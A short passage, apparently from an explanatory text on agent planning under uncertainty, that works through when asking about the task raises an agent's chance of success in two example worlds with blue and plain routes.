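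The same scores show when it is worth asking someone about the task. In World 3, an agent that first learns whether the task allows water can take the blue route if it does and the plain route if it doesn't. With B and C equally likely, this raises its average chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95. If the plain route worked only half the time, asking would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.75. In World 2, asking does not help the planner, because the plain route satisfies both formulas every time.
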